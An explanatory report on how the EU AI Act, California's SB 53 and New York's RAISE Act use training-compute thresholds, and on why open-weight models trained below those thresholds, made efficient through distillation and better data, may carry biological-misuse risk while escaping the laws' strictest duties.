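# Openly released AI models with biological capability below legal compute thresholds

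## Why laws on advanced AI count training compute

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place special duties on the developers of the most advanced AI models. All three laws identify the models they cover mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a cut-off known as a compute threshold. The two state laws set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

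Compute thresholds are fairly easy to apply, but the amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A developer might train a model with worrying biological capability using less computation than the legal threshold, and then publish it for anyone to download. Researchers and legislators disagree about how likely this is and whether the law should try to prevent it.

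### Training compute and how to estimate it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. During training, the model processes a huge body of text split into tokens, which are short words or parts of words. The model predicts each token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

Two quantities therefore drive the total: the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens, D. The research group Epoch AI, in *Estimation*, sets out the arithmetic. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a prediction costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Working back from the error to find how each parameter should change costs about twice that, another 4. The sum gives the standard estimate of training compute, C:

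C ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B for download in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta reported the same figure, and *Compute-intensive models*, an online table of large AI models, also lists it. The model's training compute is nearly four times the AI Act's threshold and well under the one in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

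Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one NVIDIA A100, a chip built for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 A100s. In practice it would take two to three times as many, because large training runs typically achieve only 30 to 50% of the chips' full speed, according to Epoch AI.

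The formula also shows why a model's size is a poor guide to its training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include worked examples. One model with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has more than six times the parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, and comes to 7.5 × 10^22. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network, Epoch AI counts only the active part, so a very large model can have a relatively low compute figure. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters that uses 30 billion of them per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens would come to about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the AI Act's threshold.

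### Why nobody can recall an open model

Most people use the best-known AI models through the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, fix faults or withdraw the model. But anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run them on their own hardware and modify them, for example by retraining the model to drop the refusals its developer built in.

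Training a leading AI model may take 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a developer had shared the weights with a limited group, the authorities might still be able to stop them spreading, though Barnett thinks they would struggle to verify that nobody had made further copies. After a public release with thousands of downloads, they could no longer stop the spread. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is writing about models dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. The point about copying applies to any file on the internet, whether or not one shares that aim.

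If a regulator overlooks a model that runs on its developer's servers, it can step in later and still prevent much of the harm. But tests and safeguards for an open-weight model have to come before publication if they are to prevent misuse.

Biological weapons feature prominently in arguments for such caution. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, listed the dangers of powerful models, starting with models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The concern is uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's success at a task compared with the tools they already have. A lack of expertise is one of the things that can keep a malicious person from making a working biological weapon, and a language model might supply that expertise. A pathogen can also spread well beyond where it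 is released, so a single success could be enough for a disaster. A company that runs a model on its own servers has at least some chance of noticing a user who asks for such help, but nobody is in a position to notice when the model runs on the user's own machine.

### The case for counting compute

Executive Order 14110 contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere. It required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes. The AI Act followed in June 2024 with a threshold of 10^25. That year, California's legislature also passed SB 1047, which used the 10^26 figure, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes his veto message, which described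 the key question as whether to regulate by the cost and number of computations or by a system's actual risks. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act both use its 10^26 figure.

Legislators use training compute as an indirect measure mainly because it roughly tracks general capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of how far its predictions miss. Lower loss tends to bring better performance on real tasks, although performance improves less smoothly than loss. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, gives the well-known example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Sudden gains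 like this are a reason to look closely at any model trained on an unusual scale, because its developer may not know in advance what it will be able to do.

Developers can also estimate a model's training compute, even before training starts. The European Commission uses a second, lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to judge whether a model is general-purpose at all. It justifies this use of compute by saying that compute combines model size and quantity of data into one number that is "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate", and it asks for accuracy only to within 30%. Because companies plan large training runs carefully, they know the approximate total in advance, whereas they can test a model's capabilities only once there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler point out that knowing the compute early lets lawmakers require precautions during training, such as security against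 theft of the weights.

Training compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million in computing and one of 10^26 about $70 million. They assume a cheap rental price for chips and leave out salaries and experiments, so the true costs are higher. A university group or a small start-up could rarely spend that much, so a high threshold spares them the paperwork without a special exemption. But the computing power that a dollar buys for machine learning had been doubling about every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually reaches smaller organisations.

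Defenders of compute thresholds claim that cloud companies could in principle confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. This advantage is still mostly unrealized. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) observes that neither the AI Act nor the executive order came with an independent technical way to check compute use. Both relied on figures that developers reported themselves.

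### Heim and Koessler against Hooker

The two fullest statements of the dispute date from 2024, when no known model had yet passed 10^26 FLOP. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defended compute thresholds, but only as an "initial filter". They argued that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, but that none of these links is tight, which makes compute "a very crude proxy for risk". In their view, crossing the threshold should oblige a developer to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results should decide which safeguards the model needs. Other fields of regulation work in a similar way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then carries out a full risk assessment. Heim and Koessler accepted that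 capability tests are a better guide to danger, but thought them too slow and difficult to serve as the first step.

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the filter itself was unsound, because smaller models were improving too fast for a fixed number to mean much. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among those with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had overtaken Falcon, which has 180 billion. Hooker attributed the change to better data, better training methods and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), and noted that thresholds took little account of these. She also complained that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

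The leaderboard compares models by parameters, which weakens it as evidence about compute. As the Commission's examples show, training a small model on enough text can use a great deal of compute, and some of the improvement Hooker describes could come from that. Hooker also predicted that as smaller models improved, some that deserved an audit would avoid one by falling under the threshold. That prediction does not depend on the leaderboard. The essay proposed a moving threshold that would pick out the top 5 to 10% of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures. Where governments fear biological misuse, the index would include tests of biological capability.

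Heim and Koessler revised their paper after Hooker's essay appeared and replied that the essay lacked nuance about the purpose of thresholds. They agreed that better algorithms were reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance, but expected this to happen gradually enough for regulators to adjust. They also conceded that "certain low-compute models could present significant risks", and left those risks partly to other kinds of regulation.

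That concession matters more for open-weight models than it may have seemed to in 2024. When an initial filter flags a harmless model, later tests will show that it is harmless, and the developer loses only some time and money. But a dangerous model that the filter misses gets no further tests, so nobody discovers the danger until the model is in use. That may be tolerable when the model runs on a company's servers, but if anyone can download it, it may be too late to do anything.

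Defenders of compute thresholds argue that dangerous abilities should appear first in the models that cost the most to train. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes this case using bioweapons as its example. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that scrutiny of the leading models could give society time to prepare defences before cheaper models gain the same abilities. This argument supports watching the most expensive models closely, but it also assumes that the abilities will spread. The value of the warning depends on how long that takes and whether anyone uses the time to prepare.

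Events since 2024 have supported Hooker's side more than the other. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 article by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind, argues that compute was a reasonable proxy for capability when the EU drafted the AI Act, but that the relationship is "steadily breaking down" as developers find ways to add capability outside the main training run. It does not call for abolishing compute thresholds, because compute remains comparable between companies and the most capable models will probably still be the ones with the largest budgets. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends the thresholds on more practical grounds, arguing that cost and compute may be the only workable proxies until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well. The EU's legislators also hedged, describing compute in Recital 111 of the AI Act as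 "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and the threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks.

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The same threshold can therefore cover more models than a regulator with limited staff can handle and still miss an efficient model that deserves attention. Raising or lowering it makes one of these problems worse.

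### The argument in four premises

The claim that these laws leave a dangerous gap, and that legislators should close it, rests on four premises:

1. Coverage under the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act turns on training compute, so a model below the relevant threshold usually escapes the strictest duties.
2. Developers can reach a given level of capability with less compute, through distillation or more efficient training.
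3. Some open-weight models below the thresholds have worrying biological capability.
4. Covering those models would reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.

Each of these premises needs its own evidence. Reducing the compute needed for training does not by itself produce a model that could help someone make a weapon, since a model can do well on general benchmarks and still give a would-be attacker little uplift. Even if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, wider coverage might not help, because the developer may be beyond the reach of the law or the weights may already be on thousands of computers. We begin with the text of the laws.

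## What the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover

All three laws count operations, but passing the threshold has a different legal effect in Europe than in the two states. Under the AI Act, passing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption about the model's capabilities, which the developer may contest. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, passing 10^26 operations makes a model a "frontier model", and almost every duty in the two laws depends on that term.

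### General-purpose models under the AI Act

The AI Act's rules on models cover "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Because this definition gives developers little to measure, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use training compute as an indicator. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. That is roughly the compute used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

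The indicator has exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the 10^23 FLOP threshold but is not general-purpose, because it can do only one thing. Models that only play chess or forecast the weather are also excluded, regardless of their training compute. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

The guidelines do not mention models trained on genomes or protein sequences, but the same reasoning seems to exclude most of them. The state laws probably exclude them too, since both cover only "foundation models", which must be trained on a broad data set and designed for general use. None of the three laws has a lower threshold for biological models like the one in the executive order, so specialised biological models are largely outside them for reasons unrelated to how much compute they used.

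Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

Open-weight developers are exempt from the first two duties, and need no EU representative, if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. They must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data, but neither requirement concerns whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

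The exemption covers fewer models than are commonly called "open". In the European Commission's view, anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research use, or if it requires a company to seek separate permission once its user numbers pass a certain level. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires such permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The Apache 2.0 licence, which Alibaba and OpenAI have used for open-weight models, has no such condition. A developer may forbid dangerous uses and keep the exemption if the restriction is proportionate to the risk, so a licence can ban weapons work, though the ban does not stop someone who ignores the licence.

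### Models with systemic risk

The exemption does not apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's stricter class. Article 51 puts a model in that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run.

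A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice may be due before training ends. The developer can argue that its model should be taken out of the class because it is not among the most advanced, for instance by submitting benchmark results, but it cannot cite its safeguards as a reason, because the Commission treats them as part of managing the risk.

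The stricter class carries four further duties, set out in Article 55. The developer must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from developing, releasing or using the model;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules;
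- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

Recital 110 of the Act gives lower barriers to developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as an example of systemic risk. The second duty matters most for an open-weight model because it covers the risks of release itself. Under the guidelines, this duty applies from the start of the main training run and requires more thorough checks before key decisions, and publishing the weights is clearly a key decision.

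Read literally, Article 51 classifies a model with high-impact capabilities as a systemic-risk model even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. But somebody would have to establish that the model has those capabilities, and the Commission has not yet adopted the benchmarks that the Act allows it to add. Until it does, as the guidelines acknowledge, a developer's duty to notify the Commission depends only on compute, apart from a related rule for companies that modify another developer's systemic-risk model. A model below 10^25 FLOP will normally stay outside the class unless the Commission designates it individually.

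The definition also creates a problem for biological risk because "high-impact" is relative to the best current models. The European Commission expects the standard to rise as those models improve, but the knowledge a person needs to make a pathogen does not increase with it. A model could become good enough to help with that work while remaining far less capable overall than the leading models, and it would then be hard to describe its capabilities as matching those of the most advanced models.

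### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation, amended the AI Act in 2026. It came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, and mostly postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate part of the Act. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still has the 10^25 presumption, the open-source exemption with its exception for systemic risk, and all four duties in Article 55.

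The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The article also reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. An update meant to reduce how many models pass the threshold would presumably raise it, leaving more models below it.

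The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For an open-weight model, a recall order could only stop the developer from distributing it further.

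### The single test in California and New York

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. New York passed the RAISE Act the same year and then replaced its text with one much closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats SB 53's main definitions almost word for word and drops the earlier version's clause on distilled models.

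Both laws count the operations in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward for good answers) or other material modification. A developer therefore cannot restart the count by calling further training of an old model a new project. But a person is a "frontier developer" only if they have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of compute on the model. A small firm that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it lightly does not seem to qualify, even if the fine-tuning removes the model's refusals.

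Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act exempts open-weight models. Deploying a frontier model means making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes a download as well as a paid service. The RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research, and it applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

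The laws require more of "large" frontier developers, defined as those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, with details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. In their transparency reports, they must summarise those assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

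### Where biological weapons enter the state laws

Both statutes cover biological capability in their definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of model behaviour, such as giving "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a biological weapon.

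Because the definition of "catastrophic risk" refers to frontier models, the compute test comes first. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and finds in testing that it can guide a novice through producing a dangerous virus. Under SB 53's main provisions and the RAISE Act, the model poses no "catastrophic risk" because it is not a frontier model, and the company could publish the weights without telling either state about the test result. The same model would be well above the EU's threshold. If the company had used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the EU would not presume systemic risk either.

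For models above the compute threshold, the definition is fairly broad. It excludes information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form, but only from a source other than a foundation model. A frontier developer therefore cannot excuse its model's answers on the grounds that an open-weight model gives the same ones. So an uncovered open model can make dangerous information easy to obtain without lowering the standard for covered models.

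SB 53's whistleblower provisions, which are in the state's Labor Code, do cover models below the 10^26 threshold, because their separate definition of catastrophic risk refers to *foundation* models. They protect employees of a frontier developer who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee reasonably believes that one of the company's smaller models poses a specific and substantial danger to public health through a catastrophic risk, the company may not punish the employee for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority. The law does not give this protection to staff at firms that have trained only smaller models. The RAISE Act has no corresponding section.

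### What an uncovered model escapes

The California and New York laws mainly impose publishing and reporting duties, which uncovered developers avoid. Neither state sets a biological test that a model must pass before release. Instead, a large frontier developer must write a framework that defines its own thresholds for dangerous capability and describes how it will act on the results of assessing its models against them. If the company breaks its framework, the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York. A company that wrote an undemanding framework and followed it would comply with this part of both laws.

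These requirements are still of some use for an open-weight model. A large developer would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment before or at release, and outsiders could see whether it had tested for biological capability. The rules on incidents are less useful. California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, and New York gives them 72 hours from learning of it. Both require developers to notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a developer that cannot see how people use its downloaded model may learn of an incident only from the news. California encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

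A developer the law doesn't cover avoids more obligations in the EU than under the state laws, because Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. A covered developer that concluded its model gave real help with biological weapons would have to reduce that risk, which for an open-weight model might mean not publishing the weights. An open-source developer below 10^25 FLOP doesn't even have to keep the technical documentation from which the AI Office might learn of such a result. The state laws leave out more models because their threshold is ten times higher, but each model left out of the EU rules escapes stronger protections.

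The state laws also have two separate gaps, which proposals to widen the laws sometimes treat as one. The compute gap covers every model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, whoever made it. For such a model, a company with $100 billion in revenue has no duties under the RAISE Act and few under SB 53 beyond the whistleblower rules. This is true even if the company's other models make it a large frontier developer, because its framework has to cover only its frontier models.

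The revenue gap in SB 53 and the RAISE Act concerns models trained with more than 10^26 operations by developers with revenue of $500 million or less. A well-funded start-up with few customers could train such a model. It would have to produce the short transparency report and incident reports, but not a framework or a summary of risk assessments. The civil penalties in both laws apply only to large frontier developers, so the start-up would not face them for breaching these duties. The AI Act has no revenue test for its systemic-risk class.

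To require a published biological risk assessment from a small developer of an efficient model, a legislature would have to lower both the revenue limit and the compute threshold. Lowering only the compute threshold would cover models from smaller companies, but only under the lighter duties. Lowering only the revenue limit would still leave out models below 10^26 operations.

### Six open-weight models

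The table applies these rules to six models released between July 2024 and February 2026. The first has about 30 billion parameters. Developers supplied the parameter and training data figures. Four of the compute totals are calculated as 6 × N × D, where N counts only active parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

| Model, developer and release | Parameters (active per token) | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
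|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Alibaba, April 2025 | 33 billion (all) | 36 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24, calculated | General-purpose, below 10^25 | Not a frontier model |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI, August 2025 | 117 billion (5.1 billion) | Not published | 2 to 4 × 10^24, uncertain | General-purpose, below 10^25 | Not a frontier model |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek, December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24, calculated | General-purpose, below 10^25 | Not a frontier model |
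| GLM-5, Z.ai, February 2026 | 744 billion (40 billion) | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24, calculated | General-purpose, below 10^25 | Not a frontier model |
| Kimi K2, Moonshot AI, July 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24, calculated | General-purpose, below 10^25 | Not a frontier model |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta, July 2024 | 405 billion (all) | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25, published | Presumed to have systemic risk | Not a frontier model |

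The estimate for gpt-oss-120b is the weakest because OpenAI did not publish the number of training tokens. It did report that training took 2.1 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so the run would have used about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP at full speed. Training usually runs at 30 to 50% of full speed, which gives the range in the table. If OpenAI trained at lower precision, the chips could have worked about twice as fast and the total would be higher.

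The calculated figures are probably somewhat low as well. The formula covers only the main training run. It leaves out later reinforcement learning, for which developers seldom publish compute, and the generation of synthetic data, which the EU counts if the data are not public. Qwen3-32B and GLM-5 are closest to the AI Act's threshold of 10^25, at around 70% of it. If their true totals were 30% higher, the margin of error that the Commission accepts, both would still be below the threshold, but a larger omission could put either model above it.

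Qwen3-32B has about one thirtieth of Kimi K2's parameters but was trained with more than twice as much compute. Of the six models, only Llama 3.1 405B, the oldest, crosses the EU's threshold. Meta could now try to rebut the presumption by arguing that a model from 2024 no longer matches the most advanced ones, and it would have a good case under the Act's definition. For now, the presumption applies to Llama but not to several newer models that outperform it on many benchmarks.

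None of the six models was trained with more than 10^26 operations, so neither state law covers any of them as a frontier model. Alibaba, OpenAI and Meta each have revenues far above $500 million, so the compute threshold alone excludes at least three of the models. Removing the revenue test would not change any entry in the last column.

It is less certain whether any open-weight model had passed 10^26 operations by late 2026, since the newest releases may be much larger than these. Llama 3.1 405B would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, well over twice what Meta used. A mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 167 trillion, nearly six times as many as GLM-5 used. Reinforcement learning could make up part of the difference, but outsiders are unlikely to know how much compute a developer used for it.

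### California's reservation about smaller models

In the findings that open SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that the law might miss dangerous models. It said it wanted to track "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also said that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The finding places no duty on anyone, but it makes it harder to argue that the Legislature considered models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and judged them safe.

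SB 53 also provides for a yearly review. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must keep the definition of "frontier model" aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As leading developers use more compute, following that instruction would tend to raise the compute threshold. The instruction does not direct the department to look for dangerous models behind the frontier.

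The department must also consider whether developers could tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two, while a test of biological capability does poorly on the first because it needs a trained model. The department can raise the problem of smaller models, but these criteria favour keeping a compute threshold. Its recommendations go to the Legislature, which would have to pass a new law to change the definitions. New York's rules for recommending changes are looser. From January 2028, the office that administers the RAISE Act must publish an annual report with any updates it recommends, and the law does not limit those updates to frontier models.

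## How capability reaches models trained with less compute

Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 each used less than a fifth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and newer models like these outperform it on many benchmarks. This is partly because developers now get more capability from each operation by using better data and training methods. Some also use distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Other techniques, often grouped with these, don't change training compute but make the finished model cheaper to run or more effective in use.

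### How distillation works

In ordinary training, the training program scores each prediction by the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text reads "the patient had a high" and the next token is "fever". The model learns that "fever" was right here and nothing about the alternatives. A stronger model might give "fever" a probability of 60%, "temperature" 25% and "pulse" 5%. In the classic form of distillation, the student learns to reproduce that whole spread. Ordinary training tries to make this quantity as small as possible, where q is the student's probability:

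−log q(next token)

Distillation replaces it with a sum over every token v in the vocabulary, where p is the teacher's probability:

−Σ p(v) log q(v)

Each position in the text now carries information about all the alternatives that were nearly right, so the student model typically needs less text to reach a given level of performance.

To train a student model on a teacher's probabilities, a developer usually needs the teacher's weights, because companies that run closed models on their own servers mostly return only text. But text is enough for a cruder kind of distillation, in which the developer sends the teacher many questions and trains the student on the answers like any other data. If the teacher writes out its reasoning before answering, the developer can train the student on that too.

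Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by the researcher Anson Ho. The 3% covers only the student. Training compute figures normally leave out the compute used for the teacher, so a distilled model looks more efficient than the whole process that produced it.

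*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a student gains from seeing the teacher's reasoning. The teacher, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, answered the same questions with its reasoning switched on and off. The researchers then trained five pretrained students, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, on 1.3 million examples. On open-ended mathematics problems, the largest student scored 54% after training on plain answers and 75% after training on reasoning, while the teacher scored 92%. On multiple-choice questions about general subjects, it came closer to the teacher, at 90% against 95%.

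The reasoning texts were 5 to 20 times longer than the plain answers, so training on them took more compute. At equal training compute, a larger student trained on plain answers usually did as well as or better than a smaller one trained on reasoning texts. The difference would matter to a company with a tight budget, but training on even the longer texts takes very little compute compared with pretraining.

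### A worked example

Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula. Training it further on 10 billion tokens of text from a stronger model adds 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^10, or 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than 0.1% of the original total. If that text included reasoning and were 20 times as long, it would still add little more than 1%.

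The developer would have to train the student model on about 40 trillion more tokens to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The student's training compute therefore doesn't show whether it was trained on a teacher model's text. That text is also affordable, at $100,000 for 10 billion tokens, assuming a price of $10 per million.

Training a student to match the teacher's probabilities throughout pretraining takes much more compute, because the teacher has to process every token the student sees. At about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a teacher with 400 billion active parameters would use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on 15 trillion tokens, more than four times the compute used to train the student itself.

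### Cheaper to train or cheaper to run

Better data and training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, even without a teacher model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure the two effects separately. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Better data is not always distinct from distillation, though, because developers now include text from existing models in their ordinary training data.

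Training a small model for a very long time has the opposite effect, because it uses more compute to reach a given capability. A common rule of thumb from DeepMind's 2022 work on the Chinchilla model is that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best performance for a fixed training compute budget. The 30-billion-parameter model in the example was trained on 500 tokens per parameter. With the same 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, its developer could have trained a 150-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens, which by that rule would have performed somewhat better. The developer accepts the weaker performance because the smaller model costs a fifth as much to run. The longer a small model is trained, the closer it gets to the legal compute thresholds.

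Quantization stores each parameter of a trained model in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 would shrink the 30-billion-parameter model from about 60 gigabytes to 15. The model usually gets slightly worse. Quantization matters for misuse because it lets more people run an open-weight model, but it doesn't change the training compute.

Users can also apply more compute when they run a model, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem several times. Reasoning models rely on this extra compute, which the training total doesn't include. Comparisons based on training compute therefore overstate their efficiency relative to older models, since some of the compute has moved from the developer to the user. For someone with one important question, the extra compute may be trivial.

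### How fast the required compute is falling

Researchers usually measure efficiency gains by how much less compute it takes each year to reach a fixed level of performance. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho estimates that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, but he gives a wide range and calls the evidence shoddy. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and benchmarks go out of date too quickly to show long trends.

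An earlier paper, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around the second problem by combining 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models. It then assumed that a model's capability, C, depends on its training compute, F, as follows:

C = k × log F + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the data and methods. The average k across three generations of Llama models was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore improved by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The least reliable input is k, which was estimated from only 12 models. The Llama 2 models alone would imply a fourfold annual improvement, and the Llama 3.1 models alone a twentyfold one.

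In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) used a simpler method. For each of a series of benchmark scores, Scher measured how quickly the least compute any model had used to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Taking other studies into account, Scher judged the rate to be about 20-fold a year.

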